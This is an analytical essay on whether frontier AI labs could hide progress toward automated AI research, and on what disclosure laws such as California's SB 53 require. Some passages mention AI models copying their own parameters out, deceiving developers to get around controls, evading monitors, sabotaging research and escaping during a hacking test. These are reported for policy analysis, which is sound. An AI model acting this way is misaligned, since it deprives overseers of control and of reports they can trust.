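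Hidden progress would be easier to see in how a company uses its finished models. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power a company uses to run models for its own staff with what it uses to serve customers. When a company simply grows, both rise together. If agents take over more of the research, internal use should grow faster. The ratio of internal to customer use could also rise because customers left, and a more efficient model could hide a real increase in internal use.

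Outsiders don't know this ratio for any frontier developer. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes on running models. The best clue is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This is good evidence of a rapid change, but it doesn't show how large the share has become. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. It could have grown from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.01% to only 1%.

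Customers might notice if a developer moved a large share of its chips from serving them to research, because it would have to raise prices, tighten usage limits or turn people away. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September 2026, but the popularity of GPT-6 Astra is enough to explain that.

### Hiring, departures and new companies

Staff numbers at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could keep hiring for a long time as it automates its research, because people become more valuable while they are still the bottleneck. A researcher who can direct a hundred agents is worth more than one who can't, so a company with good agents may want more researchers until it no longer needs people to do the research.

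Rapid hiring is decent evidence against full automation but weak evidence against partial automation. A hiring freeze would be ambiguous too, since companies also stop hiring when they run short of money or change strategy.

Comparing staff with computing power is more useful than counting staff alone. If a company's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and its staff 2.5-fold, computing power per employee grows by about a third. If hiring slowed to 1.2-fold while computing power kept growing 3.3-fold, computing power per employee would nearly triple in a year. That could mean the company was replacing researchers with agents, or that it had just opened a very large data centre. Outsiders can make this comparison only roughly, because total staff includes salespeople and lawyers.

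Departures are harder to interpret. The trade report *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) describes four prominent people who left Google in August 2026 to automate the scientific method, and groups them with a new class of companies betting on a closed loop in which AI improves the machinery that produces AI. Their departure shows that experienced people think the approach is promising, or at least that investors will pay for it. But anyone who had seen a working loop at Google would lose access to it, and to Google's computing power, by leaving. So the departures may be slight evidence that Google doesn't have one, unless the four thought they could quickly rebuild it elsewhere.

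New companies also have a reason to describe their work in fashionable terms. *Beyond Superintelligence* tries to separate genuine recursion from the marketing around it. A start-up's claim to be building self-improving AI is good evidence of what investors want to fund, but not of what larger companies have built.

### Patents and stated targets

Patents are probably the least useful kind of evidence. They would usually reveal a method later than the company's own announcements, because patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, whereas the longest known delay before a frontier developer confirmed one of the five best-documented models was about ten months. A developer with an excellent training method would also have good reason to keep it as a trade secret, since a patent would require the developer to explain the method, and it would be hard to tell whether a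 rival was using it inside its own data centre. The absence of a patent is therefore about equally likely with or without major hidden progress, and a published application doesn't show that the method worked.

OpenAI's stated target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, and Chan and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that one was a few years away. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that some AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. A company that already had such a system would have little reason to predict one two years away, unless it wanted to mislead people. The dates therefore suggest that none of the three companies had one when these statements were made.

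A change in a company's target date would be more informative than the date itself. If a company moved its target forward by a year and no published result explained the change, outsiders would have reason to suspect an unpublished result. But companies also set ambitious targets to attract staff and investors, and they can define a target so that it is easy to meet.

Loose definitions can make a company appear to change its mind. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said in early 2026 that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was "a present phenomenon", according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. In a June essay, Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement had not been reached and was not inevitable. The essay used a stricter definition than Hubinger did, so the two statements need not reflect any change at the company.

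### What the unpublished work probably contains

Spending, hiring and the pace of releases, together with published experiments, company figures and interviews, support a rough grading of what frontier developers have not published. "Near certain" means it would be surprising if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had no such work. "Plausible" means a company could do the work with known methods and has a reason to. "Unsupported" means no public evidence points to the work, though it may still exist.

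| Likely contents | Grade | Main reason | What outsiders still don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments that AI agents run | Near certain | Companies say so, and OpenAI's internal use of coding models has risen steeply | How many of the experiments agents also design |
| Cheaper ways to train and run models | Near certain | Efficiency improves quickly while companies publish few methods | How much of the gain AI found |
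| Training environments and AI-generated data | Near certain | Current training methods depend on them | How far AI builds them without help |
| Tests of dangerous abilities in unreleased models | Near certain | Companies publish some of these results when they release a model | Results for models they never release |
| Agents that repeatedly revise their own tools | Plausible | University researchers and a small company have done it cheaply | Whether the gains continue |
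| Agents that propose changes to training | Plausible | AlphaEvolve already improves parts of training that people choose | Whether agents choose well |
| A self-improving loop without human direction | Unsupported | Companies' figures still show people directing the work | Whether a small, separate project exists |
| A project to build self-copying systems | Unsupported | Known work consists of tests | Almost everything, if such a project exists |

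The case that developers do efficiency work they don't publish is especially strong. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect differ widely, but several suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to between a third and a tenth of the previous year's level. Developers' papers describe few of the methods behind these improvements.

In a training environment, a model learns by trial and error on simulated tasks that are scored automatically. Cunningham and colleagues say that companies spend substantial resources on data for this later stage of training, and that AI systems could help design future environments. Outsiders may be able to estimate some of the spending from the accounts of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Companies have also used models to produce training data. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports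 that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which one model helps generate data for the next.

The two plausible items are small steps beyond what companies have already described. Transformer reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to build itself, which is ordinary automation if engineers chose and approved each change. Letting agents revise their own tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, would cost a very small part of a frontier developer's budget, so outsiders can't tell from spending figures whether a developer has tried it.

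Public evidence suggests that in mid-2026 AI still lacked abilities it would need to run a self-improvement loop without human direction. Der Spiegel reported that people still decided which part of the code AI should improve, and that AI wasn't yet good enough at evaluating its own results. An open-ended loop might stop after its first round if there is no way to tell good changes from bad ones.

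There is much less evidence about a self-copying project. The only known work by developers tests whether copying is possible. But a team of ten with a small number of chips could build a self-copying system without any visible change in hiring or chip purchases. The "unsupported" grade therefore mostly reflects how little outsiders could expect to see.

### What public tests show about acceleration

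A sudden acceleration should eventually appear in the abilities of released models. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months for several years, then about every three and a half months in more recent models. Its growth rate therefore rose from 3.3-fold to nearly 11-fold a year. The tasks mostly involve software, so the trend might not hold for other work.

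Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures: the time horizon, an index that combines many benchmarks, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight possible curves to the earlier results and checked how well each curve predicted the later results. This guards against choosing a dramatic curve just because it fits the past.

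Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best explanation was a jump in ability when reasoning models arrived in 2024, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because there was too little early data to detect a change. The other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and developers have focused their training.

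This acceleration happened because companies found a better way to train models and use computing power, and there is no need to assume that AI systems discovered it. A faster trend is therefore weak evidence of self-improvement unless outsiders can rule out other causes. OpenAI had an early version of its first reasoning model ten months before it released one, so the acceleration was under way inside the company well before public tests could detect it.

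Release intervals are easier to follow but less informative. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview two months after that. He thought this might be the start of an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. A company can also divide the same progress into more releases. Opus 4.8 is only one point above Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. A company that kept its best models internal might release fewer as its research got faster, so hidden progress could shorten or lengthen the intervals.

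Access to a company's internal data reduces uncertainty about its progress, but estimates still depend on how the data is analysed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data. Its best estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

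The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check that share. They can reasonably believe that Anthropic's progress got faster, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about why.

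### How much faster research can get before outsiders notice

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues about the METR assessment that a moderate acceleration in public scores may require a much larger acceleration in the work behind them. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Progress in AI comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units without buying chips any faster, better methods have to contribute three units, so researchers must find improvements three times as fast. Finding improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.

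Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Her estimate is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic staff informally report, but it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Tripling the rate of discovery would take only about 4.3 times as much labour if labour accounted for three-quarters of the effect, but 81 times as much if it accounted for a quarter, which is hard to believe.

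By the same calculation in reverse, if AI tripled the effective labour of a company's researchers, they would find improvements about 1.7 times as fast, but overall progress would be only 37% faster. METR had far better data than the public, and its results still ranged from 10% to 190% faster depending on the method of analysis. Outsiders relying on an index could easily miss a speedup that everyone inside the company had noticed.

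Outsiders who track public models would also notice a speed-up late. Suppose a company's models normally gain one point a month on an index, the pace doubles on 1 January, and each model becomes public three months after the company has it. If outsiders aren't convinced until public models are three points above the old trend, they would be convinced at the end of June, after three months of faster progress plus the three-month delay. By then the company's internal models would have gained 12 points since 1 January, twice the 6 expected from the old trend.

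### Whether an intelligence explosion could stay secret

Some argue that an intelligence explosion could happen in secret because better software doesn't require new chips. If a company's agents find a better training method, the company can use it on the machines it already has, and the resulting model may find further improvements. The company also decides what to release, so outsiders might keep testing older models throughout.

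Chan and colleagues give another reason why even good measurements could fail. A company might automate nearly all its research and see little acceleration because one task still needs people. Automating that task could then speed up progress a lot while barely changing the measured share of automation. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does its part of the work instantly, raising that part from 95% to 99% increases the possible speedup from 20-fold to 100-fold.

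The need for computing power is the best reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion could go far in secret. Researchers have to test their ideas, and some improvements work well only in larger training runs. Self-improvement could therefore slow down until the company got more chips, and outsiders could see it buying them.

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiply three factors:

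(growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort) × (gain in research per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

They estimate the first factor at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

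The researchers put the actual gain in output at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which launched alongside Claude Code in February 2025, and Anthropic staff had since reported a fourfold gain. Compounding 9% over 16 points gives roughly a fourfold gain. The researchers think the reported figure is too high, which would put the true gain per point even further below the threshold, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

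The more recent 12-fold figure is less reassuring. At 15% per point, a 12-fold gain would take about 18 points, only slightly more than the 16 that Opus 4.8 had already gained. Newer models presumably score higher, so the average gain per point may still be below 15%, but not by much. But these figures are informal reports of how much faster people work, and labour is only one part of research. The calculation can't settle whether the loop is close to sustaining itself, though it shows which measurement would help most.

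Several months of much faster research could therefore stay secret, especially at a company that used its existing chips and released models late. A longer explosion would probably need more chips, electricity and money, which would make it harder to hide. But those signs might not help outsiders much if the most important progress came in the first few months. The acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin with easily checked tasks, such as programming and mathematics, than with the broader abilities that would quickly affect the economy.

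### Which measurements outsiders can make

Outsiders are at a considerable disadvantage in measuring AI research automation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that developers are best placed to track it, and that inferences from indirect signals would be "far less reliable." The disadvantage is clearer in the table, which lists the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose and, in the last column, their rating of how reluctant a company might be to share each one.

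| Metric | Can outsiders collect it? | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | Yes, for released models | Low |
| AI compared with people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Yes, for released models, but at some expense | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Yes, for released models | Low to moderate |
| Computing power needed for a given ability | Roughly | Low to moderate |
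| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Numbers only, from sources such as LinkedIn | Moderate to high |
| How the company divides its computing power | Roughly, from spending | High |
| Computing's share of research spending | No, except by guesswork | Moderate |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Only if staff agree to answer | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | No | Low to moderate |
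| AI's part in major decisions | No | High |
| What agents may do without approval | No | Moderate to high |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | No | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | No | Moderate to high |
| How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | No | Low to moderate |

Outsiders mostly measure what a model is able to do, which may not match how much responsibility the company gives it. Even a less able model may be given too much. A list of the actions that agents can take without approval would be especially useful, since it would show whether a person still has to authorise a large training run. The list could still be misleading if managers approve every request without reading it.

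Chan and colleagues consider regular staff surveys easy to run and not very sensitive, and computing's share of research spending easy to calculate. A company therefore has less excuse for publishing neither the survey results nor the spending share than for refusing to describe how it makes major decisions. Outsiders should adjust their estimates somewhat more when those figures are missing than when that description is.

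Most of these metrics describe automation that has already happened, so they give little warning. Companies would collect most of them themselves, so Chan and colleagues suggest that independent groups help check the results.

### Several signals with one source

Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing many imperfect signals instead of relying on one. This works only if the signals can be wrong for different reasons, but signals about AI companies often share sources of error.

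Anthropic reported that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used this figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good as before. Cunningham and colleagues also list it as evidence that AI has made researchers more productive. A reader might count the report and the two papers as three separate signals, but they all rely on the same figure, so all three are misleading if that figure is.

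Suppose a reader starts with a 10% estimate that a company's research has doubled in speed, and that each of the three reports is three times as likely if the speed has doubled as if it hasn't. If the reports were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to 27, and the estimate would rise to 75%. If the second and third only repeat the first, the combined ratio is still 3, and the estimate rises to 25%. Kwa's calculation adds some reasoning about what the code count implies, and if that reasoning contributes a further ratio of 1.2, the estimate becomes about 29%.

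The correct rule for two signals, A and B, is

combined ratio = (ratio for A) × (ratio for B, given that A is already known)

Signals from different sources can also have the same cause. If a company raises $20 billion, it will probably buy chips, hire researchers and lease a data centre. Each of these might be slightly more likely if the company had a secret breakthrough, but the money explains all of them. An outsider who knows about the funding should give the three together little more weight than any one of them.

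The evidence of acceleration has a similar weakness, because Epoch AI's study, METR's estimate for Anthropic and the 15% threshold all use some version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If developers have become better at training for the kinds of tests in the index, all three will be wrong in the same direction. Results from a different kind of test, such as WeirdML, are therefore more useful than another analysis of the same scores. WeirdML was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration.

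## What disclosure laws and pledges make companies reveal

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but only the company knows how its unreleased models behave and what it lets them do. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to report some of this. Most reports about internal models go to officials and stay confidential.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, even if the company never releases the model. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

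SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model has to contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A self-replicating system could clearly pose such a risk. Self-improvement isn't listed, so a company has to consider it only if it could lead to one of these harms. If agents doubled the speed of a company's research, the company wouldn't have to report anything for that reason alone.

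Each large developer must publish a framework on its website that describes how it assesses and manages these risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased parameters and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews the risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" internally. The company must follow its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. But the company largely decides what the framework requires. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the law "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

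When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. This duty applies only when the company makes a model available to someone else, so it does not cover models kept inside the company.

For internal models, the company instead sends a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has opened an online portal for these summaries. They are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and communicates in writing, according to the law as quoted on the office's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with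 a specific need to know may read them, according to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack.

The words "any assessment" leave a gap, because a company that rarely assesses its internal models has little to summarise. The framework narrows the gap, since the company has to carry out any assessments of internal use it has publicly promised, but a company that wanted to report less could promise fewer assessments.

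Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Lawmakers narrowed the definition before passing the bill, so the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control now counts only if it causes death or injury.

A developer whose model copied its own parameters to an outside server without anyone getting hurt would probably have to report this only if the model had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in summer 2026 did not clearly meet this definition. There were no known injuries, and the models were taking a hacking test, although the test wasn't designed to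 make them escape.

SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but SB 53 doesn't list journalists as recipients. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give whoever reports through it monthly updates on the investigation. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from it. An engineer on a self-modifying project might not qualify, although an older California law protects employees regardless of role when they report legal violations to certain bodies.

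A company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless it speaks in good faith and has reasonable grounds. Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more.

### What the public can learn from SB 53

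| Document | Who can read it | What it could reveal about self-improving or self-copying systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | Anyone, with redactions | How the company says it limits internal use, and when it changes those limits |
| Transparency report | Anyone, with redactions | Risk assessments of models it releases |
| Summary of internal-use risk | A few state officials | Possibly the dangers of unreleased models |
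| Incident report | State officials, who may pass it to other parts of government | Whether an incident involved internal use |
| Whistleblower report | The recipient, and other officials if the attorney general passes it on | Whatever the employee knows |
| Annual reports from 2027 | The governor and legislature, and presumably the public | Combined information without company names |

Changes to the frameworks are probably the most useful public evidence. If a company's framework set conditions for letting a model run experiments unsupervised, and the company relaxed them, it would have to publish the new version and justify the change. Readers wouldn't see the results that led to the change, but they would know that the company had found a reason to make it.

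*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, published on Public.Law, lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A marked redaction is more informative than an ordinary omission, because readers know something was removed and can ask about it. But a company can avoid the redaction by leaving the subject out of the document.

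From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce one on whistleblower reports. Both will combine and anonymise the information. The incident form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so the office could publish a separate count of those incidents, though the law doesn't require it to.

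Anonymity matters a lot when there are few companies. If the first report describes one incident in which a model deceived its developer, and five companies are equally likely to be the source, a reader can assign each a probability of only 20%. A report of no incidents would also be weak evidence about self-copying, because a model could copy itself without meeting the definition of an incident. The count could also fall because California may let companies follow equivalent federal reporting rules instead, and those rules need not require companies to report anything to the state.

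Lawmakers dropped two provisions that would have given the public more information. One required independent audits starting in 2030, and the other required companies to publicly disclose risk assessments of their internal models.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's SB 53. It allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It also requires large developers to register with the Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, so officials know which companies to watch, but not which systems those companies run internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), who compare the two laws and the European rules in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found no equivalent of California's whistleblower protection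 in the New York law.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply. These rules may not cover a model that only its developer uses, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places one on the market. However, an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which the Act defines to include the company's "own use". An internal research agent combines a model with tools, so on this reading the Act would cover the model. The Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think the exemption shouldn't cover commercial model development. They also note that some important boundaries remain untested.

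The Code comes closest to requiring a description of AI research automation. Its model reports must explain how a company has used a model, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* But the Code requires these detailed reports when a company places a model on the market. For a model that never leaves the company, Kwon and Casper expect European officials to receive mainly the company's framework, a high-level description of its processes.

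| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How it reaches internal models | Covers extensive internal use, but doesn't define "extensive" | Same wording, for models with some connection to New York | Probably covers a model inside a system that the company puts into service for its own use |
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential summary every three months or on another schedule | Confidential summary every three months | Framework, with detailed reports tied to market placement |
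| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who decides when a changed model needs new disclosures | The company | The company | The company, under listed triggers such as new tools or more computing power |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. "Super Intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,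 summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Outsiders will learn about self-improving systems from the audits only if the auditors examine models in internal use and someone publishes the findings. An auditor who checks that a company has a procedure for approving agents' experiments may never look at what the agents did.

### Why internal systems fit the rules poorly

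Kwon and Casper trace the weaknesses in these laws to product regulation, in which a company develops a product, then sells it, and the danger starts with the sale. A model used for AI research doesn't follow this sequence, because it does valuable work while the company is still developing it.

It is hard to tell when the California and New York rules apply because neither state specifies whether "extensive" internal use depends on the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A model that 20 researchers use to design training runs could matter far more than one that 2,000 employees use to write emails. A federal bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 has a larger gap. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and parameters from developers, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a system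 leaves the developer's custody. A company that kept a system in its custody could refuse to cooperate for years, and officials might never learn that the system existed.

Internal systems also change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains, reconnects and gives new tools every day through February. Each change may look too small to report under the company's own criteria. Self-modification would make this problem much worse. A system that became 1% more capable each day would be about 2.4 times as capable after 90 days, without any single large change.

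Officials can also demand detailed information only if they already know that the law covers a company and which systems to ask about, but they may need that information to learn either. Customers and competitors, who reveal a lot about products on sale, reveal nothing about systems used only internally. Older industries avoid this problem by involving regulators early. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans before testing begins.

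Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to write a clearer trigger. A law could apply to any system that does important work for the company, touches sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This targets the right systems, but officials would depend on the company to identify them. Alternatively, a law could apply once a model has used a set amount of computing power, which is easier to check but would catch harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. For self-improvement, defining systems by function seems better, because an efficient research agent might do a lot with little computing power. Under a computing threshold, a company that made its agents more efficient would fall further below the threshold as its research sped up.

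### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose specific questions for developers to answer. They define an internally deployed model by the work it does, which includes AI research, producing training data and maintaining the company's core systems. A model counts even if the public can also use it, because otherwise a company could sell access to a few customers and stop treating the model as internal.

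Their questions fall into four groups:

- **Capabilities.** How do internal models relate to public ones, how do they score on tests of AI research, where are they clearly stronger, and what share of the computing for running models do they use?
- **Usage.** What tasks do they do, do they work without human steering for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
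- **Safeguards.** How does the company monitor them, and has it tried to make them fool the monitors?
- **Governance.** Which uses does the company forbid, who has access, and what will it do if a model behaves worryingly?

The researchers pick out four items for companies unwilling to answer everything: the behaviours a company watches for and its planned responses, the difference in ability between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that experts review. Knowing the difference in ability would directly help outsiders who otherwise have to guess how far public models lag. The share of changes reviewed is more relevant to recursive self-improvement. If a company reported that experts had reviewed 90% of changes to its training process in one quarter and 20% in the next, outsiders would have good evidence that people were handing over control.

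The list of forbidden uses may reveal more than it seems to. For example, the researchers include a ban on models modifying their own parameters. If a company published such a ban and later removed it, readers would know that the company was at least considering the practice. The researchers also want companies to disclose incidents such as a model's attempt to copy its parameters out of the company, whether or not anyone was hurt. SB 53 mostly doesn't require such disclosures.

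Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. They prefer this to adding a section to system cards, because a system card covers the model being released and could miss other research that agents do. To save effort, a company could publish redacted versions of the summaries it already sends to California.

### Trade secrets, security and empty reports

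Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reports how it divides its computing power, competitors may learn of a large training run long before the resulting model appears, or may respond to a shift towards internal research by speeding up their own. They suggest publishing such figures in summarised or normalised form, or giving them only to regulators and trusted third parties. But normalised figures can leave out too much. OpenAI announced a 100-fold increase in the share of research computing it used to run coding models, which was hard to interpret because the company didn't give the starting share.

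The security objection to disclosure is strongest for safeguards. A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents would help an attacker and could help a misaligned model evade the monitor. The researchers would therefore have companies publish their general methods of training models to behave well, which reveal few specific weaknesses, and send monitoring details to trusted outsiders through secure channels. Those outsiders would still hold another copy that needs protection. Kwon and Casper note that companies have legitimate concerns about leaks, security breaches and public records requests, although banks, drug companies and nuclear plants already share sensitive information with regulators.

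Confidential reporting addresses much of the commercial objection to disclosure, but it makes the public depend on officials to recognise a warning, understand it and be willing to act. A summary that describes agents choosing their own training experiments might look like routine productivity news to someone who doesn't work in AI.

Companies might also write reports that reveal very little. SB 53 requires summaries but not the underlying test data, and none of the three sets of rules gives officials an independent technical way to check a company's account. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks create a record that others can later hold against them. That seems too optimistic for internal models, because the record is useful only if outsiders learn what happened, and a company may retire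 an internal model without anyone outside ever testing it.

Mandatory reports might even reduce what companies know about their own systems. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may avoid examining its practices too closely if it would have to publish bad findings. California makes this worse by relying on "any assessment" instead of requiring particular ones. A list of required assessments would remove the excuse for not doing them, but officials would have to update it as models changed.

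### Tracking progress and waiting before using new models

OpenAI has called for a rule requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It also wants the United States to lead global standards for self-improving AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Its proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, includes common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents.

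Common measurements would probably be the most valuable part. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish success rates for their agents, but OpenAI counts tasks in which a person stepped in and Anthropic doesn't. With one definition, outsiders could compare the companies and notice sudden changes. Companies would have less freedom to choose a flattering measure but more reason to shape the official one. If a high score led to stricter precautions, they might also organise their work to stay just below the limit, for example by having a person approve each experiment without really considering it.

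Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to regulate what companies do as well as what they report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the company, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel says the wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and possibly much longer later.

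Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

If a company finishes a new model every three months, a 90-day wait would make each model available for research at about the time its successor is ready, so the newest model could never help build the next one. A 14-day wait would keep it out of research for only about 15% of that interval.

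Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that after self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude will come before AI reaches a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because the company could continue its research with older models.

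In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objects that slowing down in one country isn't enough. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he favours pausing AI research and seeking an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

The public wouldn't learn anything from a waiting period alone. Patel would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. Companies could still take time to add safeguards and wouldn't have to release every model they trained. He also accepts that the public version might refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it for their own self-improvement during the wait.

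That exception protects the company's advantage but removes much of the evidence that would help outsiders judge self-improvement. Outsiders could test the model's honesty, hacking ability and general skill, but not how well it designs training experiments. Government testers could test that too if the company gave them a version without the refusals. Patel's condition would still be a large improvement for outsiders, because a company couldn't use a model in this research for months without the public knowing it existed.

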